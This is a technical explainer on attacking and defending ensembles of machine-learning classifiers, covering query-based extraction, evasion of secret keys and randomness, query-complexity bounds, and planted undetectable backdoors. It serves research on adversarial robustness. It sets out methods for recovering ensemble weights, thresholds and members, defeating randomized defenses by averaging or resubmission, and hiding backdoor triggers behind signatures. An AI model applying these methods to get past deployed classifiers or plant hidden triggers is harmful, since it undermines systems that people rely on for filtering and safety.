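| Foggy | Members 1 and 3 | Members 1 and 2 | stop, 2 of 3 |
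| Dark | Members 2 and 3 | Members 1 and 2 | stop, 2 of 3 |

In the first ensemble, every member gets one picture wrong. In the second, two members are always right and the third is always wrong. Both ensembles give the same answers, so an attacker could query all three pictures forever without finding out which ensemble is running.

Averaged scores have the same problem. For any function h,

(f₁(x) + h(x)) + (f₂(x) − h(x)) = f₁(x) + f₂(x)

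so one member's score can be higher and another's lower by the same amount without affecting the average.

Prior knowledge narrows the possibilities. If the attacker knows that the members are linear classifiers, each flat piece of the ensemble's boundary must lie on some member's boundary. Tracing those pieces would recover the boundary of every member whose vote decides the ensemble's label for some inputs. A member whose vote never changes the label would stay hidden. To get the actual members of a more complex ensemble, an attacker would probably have to obtain them from an insider or from a device that contains them. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes both routes.

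### Copying a forest exactly

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed that an attacker can copy a random forest perfectly without finding its trees. Their attack needs more than labels. It assumes a service that explains its decisions with closest counterfactuals, where each explanation is the nearest input that would have received a different answer. The attack works as follows:

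1. Start with the whole input space as one region, and query its centre.
2. Ask for the closest counterfactual within the region.
3. For each input value that differs between the two points, split the region at the counterfactual's value.
4. Repeat for each new region. If a region has no counterfactual, all of it gets the same label.

The result is a single decision tree that gives the same label as the forest on every possible input. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, copying a forest of 25 trees took an average of 139 queries, and copying one of 100 trees took 130. The extra trees did not make the forest harder to copy because much of their content was redundant.

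The task was easy because COMPAS had only five input features, three of them yes-or-no. In the worst case, the number of regions multiplies with each added feature. Ten thresholds on each of five features could divide the space into 11⁵, or 161,051, regions, and the attack might have to query every one.

The copied tree doesn't show how many trees the forest had or what they looked like. Trees with different structures can make the same decisions. For example, a tree that approves a loan only if income and age both exceed certain limits can check either one first. McTavish and colleagues used this kind of redundancy to remove more than 15% of the leaves from many small tree ensembles without changing any label or probability. An attacker who saw the answer to every possible query could not tell the original ensemble from the compressed one.

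An attacker who only wants to evade the forest doesn't need to copy it. The closest counterfactual to an input makes the smallest change that alters the forest's answer, so if the service returns one, the attacker has an untargeted adversarial example, provided the change fits within the perturbation budget.

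## What can a defender reasonably keep secret?

A defender can usually keep at least an ensemble's members secret from an attacker who can only send queries, but that doesn't mean the defense should rely on it. The usual advice in cryptography is to keep as little secret as possible, ideally only a random key that the defender can change. Most parts of an ensemble make poor keys, and even a good key doesn't stop a query attack by itself, because the system applies the key to every input the attacker sends.

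### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's ciphers. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He used "secrecy" to mean hiding the material parts of the system, such as code books, tables and machines; the key itself stays secret. Another requirement is that users can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

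His reasons were practical. Many people in an army need the cipher, and even if every clerk is honest, the enemy can capture a code book from any of them in battle. During the Peninsular War, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his side retake Lérida and Mequinenza. Replacing a code book means getting a new one to everybody, while a new key can be a single word.

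Kerckhoffs also warned against relying too much on changing keys. He thought it essential that users could change the key, but called this a deceptive advantage because an army on a long campaign can't count on being able to do so. Once the enemy has worked out one message, they can immediately read every other message in the same key.

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, generalizes from this that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that people often forget the need for easy replacement. Under the principle, designers should assume that the enemy already has the design, but they don't have to publish it.

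Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning. They accept that a defence may keep a small amount of information secret, but the secret should meet at least two conditions:

1. The defender can easily replace it. If it leaks, there must be an efficient way to generate a new one.
2. Nobody can extract it. An attacker who queries the system should not be able to learn anything about it.

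A defender can reasonably keep secret the random numbers that the system draws afresh for each query, but not a fixed random vector added to a network's output. An attacker who has a copy of the network can recover the fixed vector with a single query by subtracting the network's scores from the system's. For example, if the network gives three classes scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the system returns 0.73, 0.19 and 0.08, the vector is (0.03, −0.01, −0.02).

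Taken literally, the second condition is very strict, because any answer that depends on a secret could reveal something about it. Kerckhoffs set a more workable standard by requiring ciphers to be unbreakable in practice, even if breaking them is mathematically possible.

### Members, weights, rule and threshold

**The list of members** fails one condition or the other, depending on where the members come from. If the defender trained them privately, an attacker will rarely identify them through queries, but replacing them after a leak means training new networks. If they are public models, the defender can swap them quickly, but the attacker can download the same models.

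Choosing 5 members from 100 public models gives about 75 million possible ensembles, compared with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values for a 128-bit cryptographic key. An attacker can run all 100 models on a few inputs, compute each possible ensemble's labels, and discard every candidate whose labels differ from the real system's. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 27 queries would be enough. Candidates that always give the same answers as the real system would remain, but any of them would work equally well for the attacker.

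**The voting weights** are easy to replace, since changing them requires no retraining. They are also easy to extract if the system averages scores and the attacker knows the members. Suppose two members give "stop" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the system returns 0.7. The first member's weight w must satisfy 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.7, so w is 0.6. For n members whose weights add to 1, the attacker needs n − 1 independent equations of this kind.

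If the system returns only labels, the weights are harder to measure, but there is less to hide. Leaving ties aside, three members choosing between two classes can combine in only four ways. Either any two members outvote the third, or one of the three always decides. An attacker who knows the members can find out which of the four applies with at most three queries, using pictures on which one member disagrees with the other two. Changing the weights may not help the defender, because many sets of weights give the same labels.

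**The aggregation rule** is part of the design, and only a handful of rules are in common use, so an attacker can try each in turn. Published scores can also reveal the rule, because an equally weighted vote among a few models produces only a few distinct vote shares. A defender can switch rules, but this also affects ordinary users because each rule has its own accuracy and refusal rate.

An attacker who sees an ensemble's scores can estimate its refusal threshold through queries, even though the threshold most resembles a key in being a single number that the defender can change quickly. Suppose an ensemble refuses to answer when its top score is below 0.8, and otherwise returns the score. An attacker can change an input gradually until the system refuses, then use binary search to find where refusals begin. The scores just before that point are close to 0.8. If the system hides its scores,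 the attacker can't read off the threshold but can still find where refusals begin, which is enough for a label-only attack. The defender also has limited room to move the threshold, since a low one lets through more mistakes and a high one rejects too many ordinary inputs.

### Secrets that leak and secrets that don't matter

People often confuse two arguments against relying on a hidden design. One is that secrets leak, whether because an employee talks, someone steals a device, or an attacker works out the secret from the system's answers. Kerckhoffs's principle is about this risk, and the remedy is a secret the defender can replace.

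The other argument is that an attacker optimising against the combined output doesn't need the secret. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message without the key has only scrambled text, but an ensemble uses its secrets to answer every query, including the attacker's. Even a key that never leaks and that nobody guesses is therefore part of F, the combined function that the attacker searches.

After a leak, a new encryption key protects future messages. Changing an ensemble's key changes F, so the attacker's existing adversarial examples may stop working, but the attacker can run the same search again on the new F. To prevent the search from succeeding, the defender has to remove the wrong answers within the perturbation budget or make them harder to find from the system's outputs.

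Secrecy can still make attacks harder, since it rules out white-box methods. Whether secret randomness can be proved to raise the number of queries an attack needs is a separate, mathematical question.

### Giving a classifier a key

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) tried to give a classifier a secret key like those used in cryptography in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. The key is a rearrangement of the image's pixels, and the rest of the design is public. The defender trains the network on rearranged images, and the system rearranges every input the same way before classifying it. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, which can go in more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ different orders, so no attacker could try them all. Each classifier has its own key and needs its own training.

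Taran and colleagues argue that no security system works without a secret, so defences against attackers who know everything will rarely be useful in practice. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data, and can see the classifier's output for any input, but doesn't know the key and can't see the rearranged image.

The defence did well against gradient attacks. On MNIST, versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack raised an ordinary network's error rate to almost 100%, but the keyed network's error rate was only 8.6% to 14.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, the keyed network's error rate was 12.1% to 13.5% under these attacks, barely above its 11.5% without an attack. But Taran and colleagues left attacks that don't use gradients for future work, even though their attacker is allowed to query the classifier.

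Rearranging the pixels shouldn't hinder many of those attacks. It doesn't alter the size of any pixel's change or the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. NES and SPSA draw their noise independently for each pixel, so the noise has the same distribution afterward, and their searches should go as they would against the same network without the rearrangement. Square Attack could lose some of its advantage, because its solid squares become scattered pixels.

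*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), by MaungMaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya, addresses a different weakness, which is that rearranging the whole image destroys its layout and makes colour photographs hard to classify. Their method divides the image into small square blocks and shuffles the values inside each block, using the same order for every block. On CIFAR-10, a network with 4 × 4 blocks classified 91.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 65.2% for the earlier method.

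The paper argues that the key meets the two conditions it cites for a secret, because nobody can extract the key from the model and the defender can replace it by retraining. But the CIFAR-10 networks were trained for 200 passes through the data, so replacing the key is slow. Smaller blocks also allow fewer keys. A 4 × 4 block with three colours has 48 values and about 10⁶¹ possible orders, while a 2 × 2 block has 12 values and only 479 million orders, which an attacker who had stolen the network could plausibly test.

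AprilPyone and Kiya designed adaptive attacks for this defence. In one, the attacker guesses the key. In another, the attacker combines gradients from 30 different keys, and in a third, the attacker trains a substitute network with their own key. The paper also includes query attacks, but the attacker runs them with the wrong key, because the threat model assumes that attackers never see outputs produced with the right one. That assumption might suit a service where each user has to supply the key. But an ordinary online classifier applies the right key to every user's query, so an attacker does see those outputs.

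### A vote among keyed networks

In a later paper, *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) report that keyed networks fail almost completely against attackers who can query them. To fix this, they propose an ensemble of nine networks, each with its own key. A majority vote decides the label, but users see probabilities from only one of the networks, the public "front-end" model. The front-end model uses 16 × 16 blocks, and the other eight use 2 × 2 blocks.

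They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and three query attacks: SPSA, Square Attack and NATTACK. NATTACK learns a distribution of perturbations likely to fool the target.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | SPSA success | NATTACK success | Square Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45% | 100% | 99.64% | 99.19% |
| One network, whole image rearranged | 65.16% | 99.70% | 99.40% | 98.80% |
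| One network, 4 × 4 blocks | 91.84% | 99.71% | 99.90% | 98.86% |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.80% | 33.47% | 40.06% | 33.50% |
| Vote among nine keyed networks | 95.56% | 8.90% | 1.73% | 0.82% |

On these figures, the vote is far more robust than an adversarially trained network and costs no accuracy. However, the attacks were probably following the wrong signal. AprilPyone and Kiya also varied the front-end model's block size while the other eight voters kept their 2 × 2 blocks:

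| Front-end block size | SPSA success | Square Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 58.33% | 11.32% |
| 4 × 4 | 30.95% | 7.12% |
| 8 × 8 | 17.39% | 3.46% |
| 16 × 16 | 8.90% | 0.82% |

Changing one voter in nine should have little effect on how hard the majority is to fool, but it would have a large effect if the attacks followed the front-end model's probabilities. The attacker would then be optimising against one network and hoping the result also fooled at least four others, which becomes less likely the more the front-end model differs from them. The paper doesn't state which output the attacks used, but this pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

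If that is right, most of the measured protection comes from misleading probabilities rather than from the keys or the vote. An attacker who knew the design would ignore the probabilities and run a label-only attack, such as RayS, on the final label. AprilPyone and Kiya ran standard attacks but do not report any adapted to their ensemble in this way.

An attacker who didn't know the design could still notice that the front-end model's top class often differs from the returned label. An ensemble made up entirely of 16 × 16 networks was only 79.6% accurate, and a single such network is unlikely to do better, so the mismatch must occur on roughly one ordinary image in six, or more.

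The ensemble might still withstand a label-only attack, because networks with different keys may fail on different inputs and the majority vote could still be correct. But the individual keyed networks in these tests had adversarial examples for nearly every image, and the results don't show how often the same input could fool five of the nine networks.

### The case for obscurity

Ensembles are somewhat hard to reverse-engineer, though less so than their reputation suggests. Some security researchers list them for this reason among the ways to hide information from an attacker, along with keeping the training data private and randomising the output. But the difficulty of reverse-engineering an ensemble does little to stop an attacker who only wants a wrong answer.

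Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, goes further and argues that the difficulty of inventing an attack could also provide security. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will find any practical attack that exists. Pavlovic calls the difficulty of inventing an attack logical complexity and measures it, roughly, by the computation needed to derive the attack program from the system's program.

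His example is a cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, an open conjecture in computer science. He suggests that such a cipher could safely protect a bank account containing a million dollars, because the proof would earn a million-dollar prize.

Pavlovic assumes that attackers can read the system's code, because reverse engineering is usually easy, so the argument above does not support hiding the design. He explains that hiding a program is harder than hiding data, because encrypted data only has to stay secret, while a hidden program also has to keep working. The same is true of an ensemble, which has to keep answering queries.

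Logical complexity also offers an ensemble little protection against query attacks, because the attacker doesn't have to invent one. Attacks such as RayS are public and work on any system that returns labels, so the attacker only has to connect one to the target.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, agree that attackers may find it harder to discover a system's weaknesses if its designers build in the best available protections and also keep the details private. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which is risky and can create a false sense of security. For an ensemble, that suggests measuring robustness against an attacker who knows everything about it, and treating any further benefit from secrecy as a bonus. Robust accuracy has been measured this way for Devvrit's vote among adversarially trained networks, but not for the vote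 among keyed networks.

### Who finds the flaws first?

Keeping a design private also affects who studies it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use a game-theoretic model to ask whether well-meaning or hostile searchers are likely to find a system's flaws first. Well-meaning searchers report flaws so that someone can fix them, while hostile ones exploit or sell them.

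Each searcher chooses one system to examine, or none. Open systems cost nothing to examine, but closed ones do. Whoever finds a flaw first gets the reward, and each searcher's chance of winning depends on their skill compared with the others examining the same system. In the simplest version, a searcher prefers the closed system when

V · (p_closed − p_open) > k

where V is the reward, k is the cost of examining the closed system, and each p is the chance of being first. Suppose k is 3, and a searcher has a 60% chance of being first on the closed system and a 20% chance on the more crowded open one. A hostile searcher with a reward of 10 compares 10 × 0.4 = 4 with 3 and chooses the closed system. A well-meaning searcher with a reward of 2 compares 0.8 with 3 and chooses the open one. The cost of getting past the secrecy therefore discourages well-meaning searchers more than hostile ones.

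Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, where no searcher could gain by choosing differently, someone who finds a flaw is more likely to be hostile when the system is closed than when it is open. With enough searchers, the overall chance that a hostile searcher finds a flaw first is also higher for a closed system.

When a fifth of the searchers are hostile, an estimated average of 100 or fewer searchers is enough in 48 of the 54 settings tested. The highest estimate was 4,303, for a case where the two groups had similar rewards, skill mattered a lot and closed systems were hard to examine. These are cautious upper bounds, so the true numbers may be much lower.

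The result depends on several assumptions:

- Hostile searchers tend to gain more from a flaw than well-meaning ones do.
- Both groups have the same range of skills.
- Closed systems cost more to examine, but determined searchers can still get in.
- At least some well-meaning searchers can examine open systems for free. If everyone has to pay even a small amount, the proof for very large numbers of searchers no longer goes through automatically, although Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers.

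The model leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw, including how long a repair takes. This matters more now that AI tools find flaws faster than developers can fix them. Park and Park suggest that slow repairs could discourage well-meaning searchers, which would strengthen their result. The model also doesn't establish whether secrecy helps a system that hardly anyone examines, because secrecy might then mean that nobody finds the flaw.

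For ensembles, the model fits design mistakes better than it fits adversarial examples. Outside researchers used the designers' released code to show that CrossMax was much weaker than reported. They could then warn people not to rely on the defence, as well-meaning searchers do in the model. An adversarial example is harder to repair. Reporting one doesn't remove it from F, and retraining the members to correct it may leave many others within the same budget.

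## Can secrecy be proved to raise the number of queries?

Secrecy provably raises the number of queries an attack needs against some classifiers, but for an ensemble picked from known models, the main theorem on the subject guarantees very little. Such proofs establish lower bounds that apply to every possible attack, including those not yet invented, whereas an experiment only measures how many queries the tested attacks needed.

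### What the attacker knows

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker with unlimited computing power. This attacker knows the task, the correct label of every input and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples or the random numbers the defender used. An attacker who also knew those could rerun the training, get an exact copy of the classifier and plan the attack without any queries.

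The task has two classes, and each query returns only a label. After at most q queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation rule p, which moves every input by at most ε. The damage is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the move. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker do at least half the damage possible with full knowledge of the classifier. The attacker must succeed with 99% probability over the defender's secret training examples and random numbers.

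Głuch and Urbanke modelled their definition of query complexity on substitute training, where the attacker makes all the queries first and then builds all the adversarial examples. Attacks such as RayS instead send new queries for every image. A high query complexity therefore doesn't guarantee that attacking a particular image takes many queries.

### The entropy bound

Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the number of queries:

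q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / P)

Here κ is the attacker's permitted chance of failure, 0.01 in the definition above. P is the probability that the best perturbation rule, chosen without any queries, does enough damage to a classifier trained with fresh secrets.

The proof is a counting argument. Each answer is one of two labels, so q answers can form at most 2^q patterns. The attacker chooses one rule for each pattern, and each rule works against at most a share P of the possible classifiers. Together, the rules work against at most a share 2^q · P, which must be at least 1 − κ. If the best single rule works against one classifier in a thousand and κ = 0.01, the attacker needs at least log₂(990) queries, which rounds up to 10.

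Głuch and Urbanke call this a bound based on the entropy of the decision boundary, where entropy means how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who lacks the secrets. If training produces nearly the same boundary every time, one rule almost always works and the bound is close to zero.

### Simple and complicated boundaries

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has a very unpredictable boundary. Głuch and Urbanke analysed one on two parallel lines of length m, one for each class, with about 2m training examples scattered along them. They prove that an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to m. The weak spots lie at long gaps between training examples, and finding one gap reveals almost nothing about gaps further along.

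This result applies only when the attacker must do more than a fixed share of the maximum possible damage, and that share may be well above half. It also concerns damage along the whole length of the lines. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier at one point only has to search nearby, so the number of queries needed shouldn't grow with m.

If the defender instead separates the two classes with a straight line, the attacker can find it with two binary searches, one near each end. Each search takes about ten queries, however many training examples the defender used. A support vector machine puts the line almost exactly halfway between the classes, so if the attacker can move an input by only a tenth of the gap, no adversarial examples exist and the query complexity is zero. A low query complexity can therefore mean either that a classifier is easy to attack or that it is perfectly robust.

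Small neural networks fall in between. Głuch and Urbanke studied networks that separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with an ellipsoid as the decision boundary. For a simplified version of the networks' errors, they prove that the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d. They expect around d² queries to be enough for the real networks, since about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid completely. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) shows how to learn another simple kind of network from its answers, and suggests that adding the right noise to those answers might make such learning provably hard.

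Accuracy can also raise the bound. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η the damage possible with full knowledge. If fresh training makes any particular point wrong with a probability of at most Cδ, the attacker needs at least

log₂(η / 3Cδ)

queries. The logarithm keeps this number small. In one experiment on the spheres, a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker with full knowledge could fool it on half of all inputs. Even if C is 1, the formula guarantees only 64 queries. With a more ordinary error rate of 5%, it guarantees 3 queries at most.

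### Injecting randomness into any classifier

Głuch and Urbanke also describe a general defence that adds secret randomness to an existing classifier. It combines averaging over noisy copies of the input with a random division of the input space. The error rate at most doubles, and the query complexity is at least proportional to

s / (√d · ε)

where s is the distance between the two classes, d is the number of input values and ε is the attacker's budget.

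The √d makes this guarantee very weak for images. If the budget is a hundredth of the distance between the classes and the unknown constant in the bound is 1, the formula gives about 71 queries for two input values, 1.8 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.2 for the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 image, which is no guarantee. To guarantee 100 queries for the larger image, the defender would have to assume a budget of about 1/52,000 of the distance between the classes. The defence may work better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

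### Choosing five members from twenty

Suppose a defender has 20 models that the attacker also knows, secretly picks five of them, and returns the majority vote. The number of possible ensembles is

20! / (5! · 15!) = 15,504

The attacker can guess one of these ensembles and build the best perturbation rule for it. That rule works if the guess is right, so P is at least 1/15,504. The entropy bound is therefore at most log₂(0.99 × 15,504), or 13.9, and the theorem can't guarantee that the attacker needs more than 14 queries.

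The guarantee shrinks further if one rule works against several ensembles. A rule that fools all five members of the guessed ensemble on nearly every input also defeats any ensemble that contains at least three of them, since three wrong votes are enough. There are 1,126 such ensembles, including the guessed one.

| What the best rule fools | Ensembles it defeats | Most queries the theorem guarantees |
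|---|---|---|
| Only the guessed ensemble | 1 | 14 |
| All five guessed members | 1,126 | 4 |
| Ten of the 20 models | 7,752 | 1 |

The figure of 14 limits the guarantee, but it doesn't prove that 14 queries are enough for an attack. An attack that short would need each query to rule out about half of the remaining ensembles, and there may be no inputs that do so. On some inputs, only one of the 15,504 ensembles might disagree with the rest, so a query there would usually rule out just that one.

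An attacker who always queries an input on which the remaining candidates disagree rules out at least one candidate with each answer, so 15,503 queries are enough to learn the function completely. The true number for this defence lies between the theorem's guarantee and 15,503.

Enlarging the pool raises the guarantee only slowly. A pool of N models has 2^N possible subsets, so the theorem can guarantee at most N queries for a secret choice from it. Similarly, it can guarantee at most 128 queries for a secret 128-bit key. These limits apply when the key or the choice of members is the only secret. If the defender trained the members on private data, there are many more possible classifiers, and the guarantee could be higher.

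Answers that carry more information reduce the number further. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a bound for an attacker who wants to identify one of M equally likely secrets with an error rate of at most κ. If each answer reveals I bits about the secret, the attacker needs at least

((1 − κ) · log₂ M − 1) / I

queries. For the 15,504 ensembles and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 12.8/I. That gives 13 queries for a two-class label (at most 1 bit) and 5 for the vote count of five members (at most 2.6 bits). An attacker who can fool the ensemble without identifying it might need fewer.

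### Weak inputs that queries can't find

The entropy bound can be far too low. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a classifier with a planted weakness that shows this. Whoever trains the classifier divides the input values into b groups and picks a secret string of b bits. For each group, the classifier checks whether the number of non-negative values is odd or even. If all b results match the secret string, the sign of one chosen input value determines the label. Otherwise the classifier behaves normally.

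Someone who knows the string can trigger the weakness from any input by flipping the signs of at most b values, plus one more to choose the label. Someone who can only send queries has to guess, and each wrong guess rules out just one of the 2^b strings. With b at 20, that takes about a million queries, even with unlimited computing power. The entropy bound guarantees at most 20. (This assumes that the classifier has no other adversarial examples within the budget.)

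A system can use a secret on every query and still reveal almost nothing about it. But this secrecy does not help a defender, because the weakness exists only if the trainer plants it. The system's weak inputs are also scattered, and unlike those of ordinary networks and voting ensembles, they have nothing nearby to guide a search.

An attacker who obtained this classifier's code could read the string. To prevent that, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the string with a digital signature. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't feasibly forge one. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the label the message specifies.

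Every input now has an adversarial example nearby, but nobody without the private key can feasibly find one of the planted examples. This holds even for an attacker who has the classifier's code, which contains only the public key. Seeing other people's planted examples doesn't help either, since old signatures don't make new ones easier to forge.

The result depends on several conditions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.
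- The attacker has limited computing power. With unlimited power, the attacker could take the public key from the code and try every possible signature.
- The trainer plants the weakness and keeps the private key secret.
- The classifier is otherwise robust. If it has ordinary adversarial examples, an attacker can use those and ignore the planted ones.

Ordinary ensembles fail the last condition on many images. Devvrit's best vote, for example, still got about 40% of images wrong under attack.

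Testers who rely on queries can't find the weak inputs either, which is a problem for the defender. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) calculates that random testing needs at least ln(1/η)/r queries to find, with probability 1 − η, a behaviour that occurs on a share r of inputs. A 99% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs takes about 4.6 million queries.

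### Using signatures as a defence

Signatures can also protect a vulnerable classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct a task in which every genuine input comes with a signature. The classifier first checks the signature and rejects the input if the signature doesn't match. An attacker who changes the input therefore has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible with limited computing power.

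Each input carries its own public key, so an attacker might try to swap in a key of their own. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the key in an error-correcting code, so that a small change can't turn it into a different key. They prove that a feasible attack can barely raise the classifier's error rate above its ordinary level. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still succeed as often as against the original classifier, if allowed to change slightly more of the input to include a forged signature.

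This construction helps the defender only if a trusted source signs the inputs before the attacker alters them. A service that accepts images from anyone has no such source. Garg and colleagues leave open whether limits on the attacker's computing power can help with practical tasks such as image classification.

For some tasks, secrecy provably can't prevent a feasible query-based attack. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) studied inputs made up of d independent values. If the classifier makes mistakes on some constant share of inputs, however small, a feasible attack can fool it on almost every input by changing around √d of the values. The attack needs only queries, a source of typical inputs and a way to look up correct labels. With 10,000 values, it would change on the order of 100.

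The theorem doesn't apply to signed inputs, because the signature depends on the rest of the input, or to photographs, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other. It also allows each changed value to move by any amount, which an ℓ∞ budget would forbid.

### Secret copies that do help

Secrecy provably helps one kind of ensemble, whose members are streaming algorithms rather than trained classifiers. A streaming algorithm summarises a long flow of data in little memory, often using random choices made at the start. Someone who sees its answers can gradually learn about those choices and then supply data that the summary handles badly.

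Hassidim and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020). The system runs many copies of an algorithm with independent random choices and returns a noisy median of their answers. The noise provides differential privacy for the copies' random choices, whereas PATE uses differential privacy to protect training data.

*Robust Algorithms on Adaptive Inputs from Bounded Adversaries* (2023) shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about √Q copies are enough to answer Q queries correctly, even if each query depends on earlier answers. A hundred copies could handle roughly 10,000 queries. The square root appears because the privacy lost over Q noisy answers grows only as √Q, and more copies let the system add enough noise to protect each copy without making the median inaccurate. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate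 Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) uses the same idea to keep most of its hidden search structures accurate.

These proofs need each copy to be reliable on any input chosen without knowledge of the copy's random choices. *Adversarially Robust Streaming via Dense–Sparse Trade-offs* (2021), for instance, assumes that a copy queried once is correct with probability 9/10. In an ensemble of classifiers, about nine in ten independently trained members would have to be right on any given input, including every input within the attacker's budget. Adversarial examples that transfer between models break this assumption.

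If it did hold for the pool of 20, with at most two models wrong on any input, every group of five would have a correct majority. The vote would then be robust even if the defender revealed which models were voting.

### Attacks that never see the model

Later theory asks whether hiding a trained model matters at all when one side has much more computing power. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every classification task that is feasible to learn has at least one of the following:

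- an attack that fools every defender with less than about the square root of the attacker's computing resources, without seeing any of their models
- a defence that withstands every attacker with less than about the square root of the defender's resources, even after the defender publishes the model

Hiding the model makes no difference to the attack in the first case, and the defence in the second case doesn't depend on hiding it. The defender keeps only a random coin flip private and uses it to help decide which inputs to flag as suspicious. This secret is easy to replace, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

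In the theorem, unlike in the rest of this section, the attacker may submit any input, not just a small change to a real one. Its guarantees are also modest. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on about 10% of inputs, while the defence keeps errors to about 25% unless the attack changes the share of flagged inputs by at least 0.005 percentage points. The theorem doesn't apply when the two sides have similar resources, so secrecy might still matter in that case.

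## Does adding randomness or distorting the scores help?

Randomness and altered scores can greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs, but they rarely remove the adversarial examples. The three main defenses are letting a randomly chosen member or subset answer each query, adding random noise to the input or output, and altering the scores while keeping the label. An attacker can average out the randomness and can ignore altered scores by using only the label.

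### What averaging costs

Suppose three of an ensemble's five members vote "stop" for a picture and two vote "speed limit". A plain majority vote always returns "stop". If the system instead picks three members at random for each query and returns their majority vote, it returns "stop" with probability 0.70, because 7 of the 10 possible trios have a "stop" majority.

An attacker can send the picture n times and go with the more common label. If the likelier label has probability p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the attacker picks the wrong one:

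P(wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

To bring this down to 5%, the attacker needs

n = ln 20 / (2(p − ½)²)

Hoeffding's inequality gives 38 repeats when p is 0.70. If one random member out of 20 answers each query and 11 of the 20 would say "stop", p is 0.55 and the inequality gives 600 repeats. At 0.51 it gives almost 15,000. These figures are cautious, and in practice about 15 repeats are enough at 0.70 and about 270 at 0.55.

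Most attacks still work when some answers are wrong. HopSkipJump estimates a direction by averaging many labels near the boundary, so a few wrong labels only weaken the estimate. If the system flips a share r of the labels at random, the attacker needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many queries, which is 6.25 times when r is 0.3 and 100 times when r is 0.45. When r is 0.5, the labels carry no information about the direction, so averaging more of them doesn't help.

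An attacker can similarly reduce noise in the scores by averaging repeated answers to the same query. Averaging k answers divides the noise by √k, so 25 answers reduce it to a fifth. Averaging also defeated the noise in the defence that CrossMax comes from.

Randomness can also reveal the votes, as PATE's noise does. When one randomly chosen member answers each query, the labels come back in proportion to the votes, so an attacker can measure the vote share by repeating a query.

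### When one wrong answer is enough

Some attackers need the system to fail only once, for example to get a single malicious file past a filter. If the system is randomized, they can resubmit the same input until it fails. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". If the system is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. At 99% accuracy on an input, 69 attempts give the attacker an even chance of success.

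Repeated attempts are a serious problem for ensembles that pick a random member for each query. With three members, an attacker needs to fool only one, because the chance of ten correct answers in a row is then (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, with a version that used the same noise for every query. As the number of attack attempts grew, the random version became less robust than the fixed one, even with the 100 noisy copies the original design used.

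### Fixing the randomness

A defender can compute the random choice from the input and a secret key, so that an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query exactly. As with PATE's stored answers, the attacker can get round this by changing the picture slightly, because the system then makes a new random choice while the members' outputs hardly change. Averaging over 38 such near-copies works about as well as averaging over 38 exact repeats would without the key. NES and HopSkipJump wouldn't need adjusting, because they already send a different input with each query.

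The defender could instead use one random choice for all inputs, as Lucas and colleagues did. The attacker then can't remove the effect of that choice by averaging over near-copies of an input, but the system is now a fixed function that the attacker can search in the usual way.

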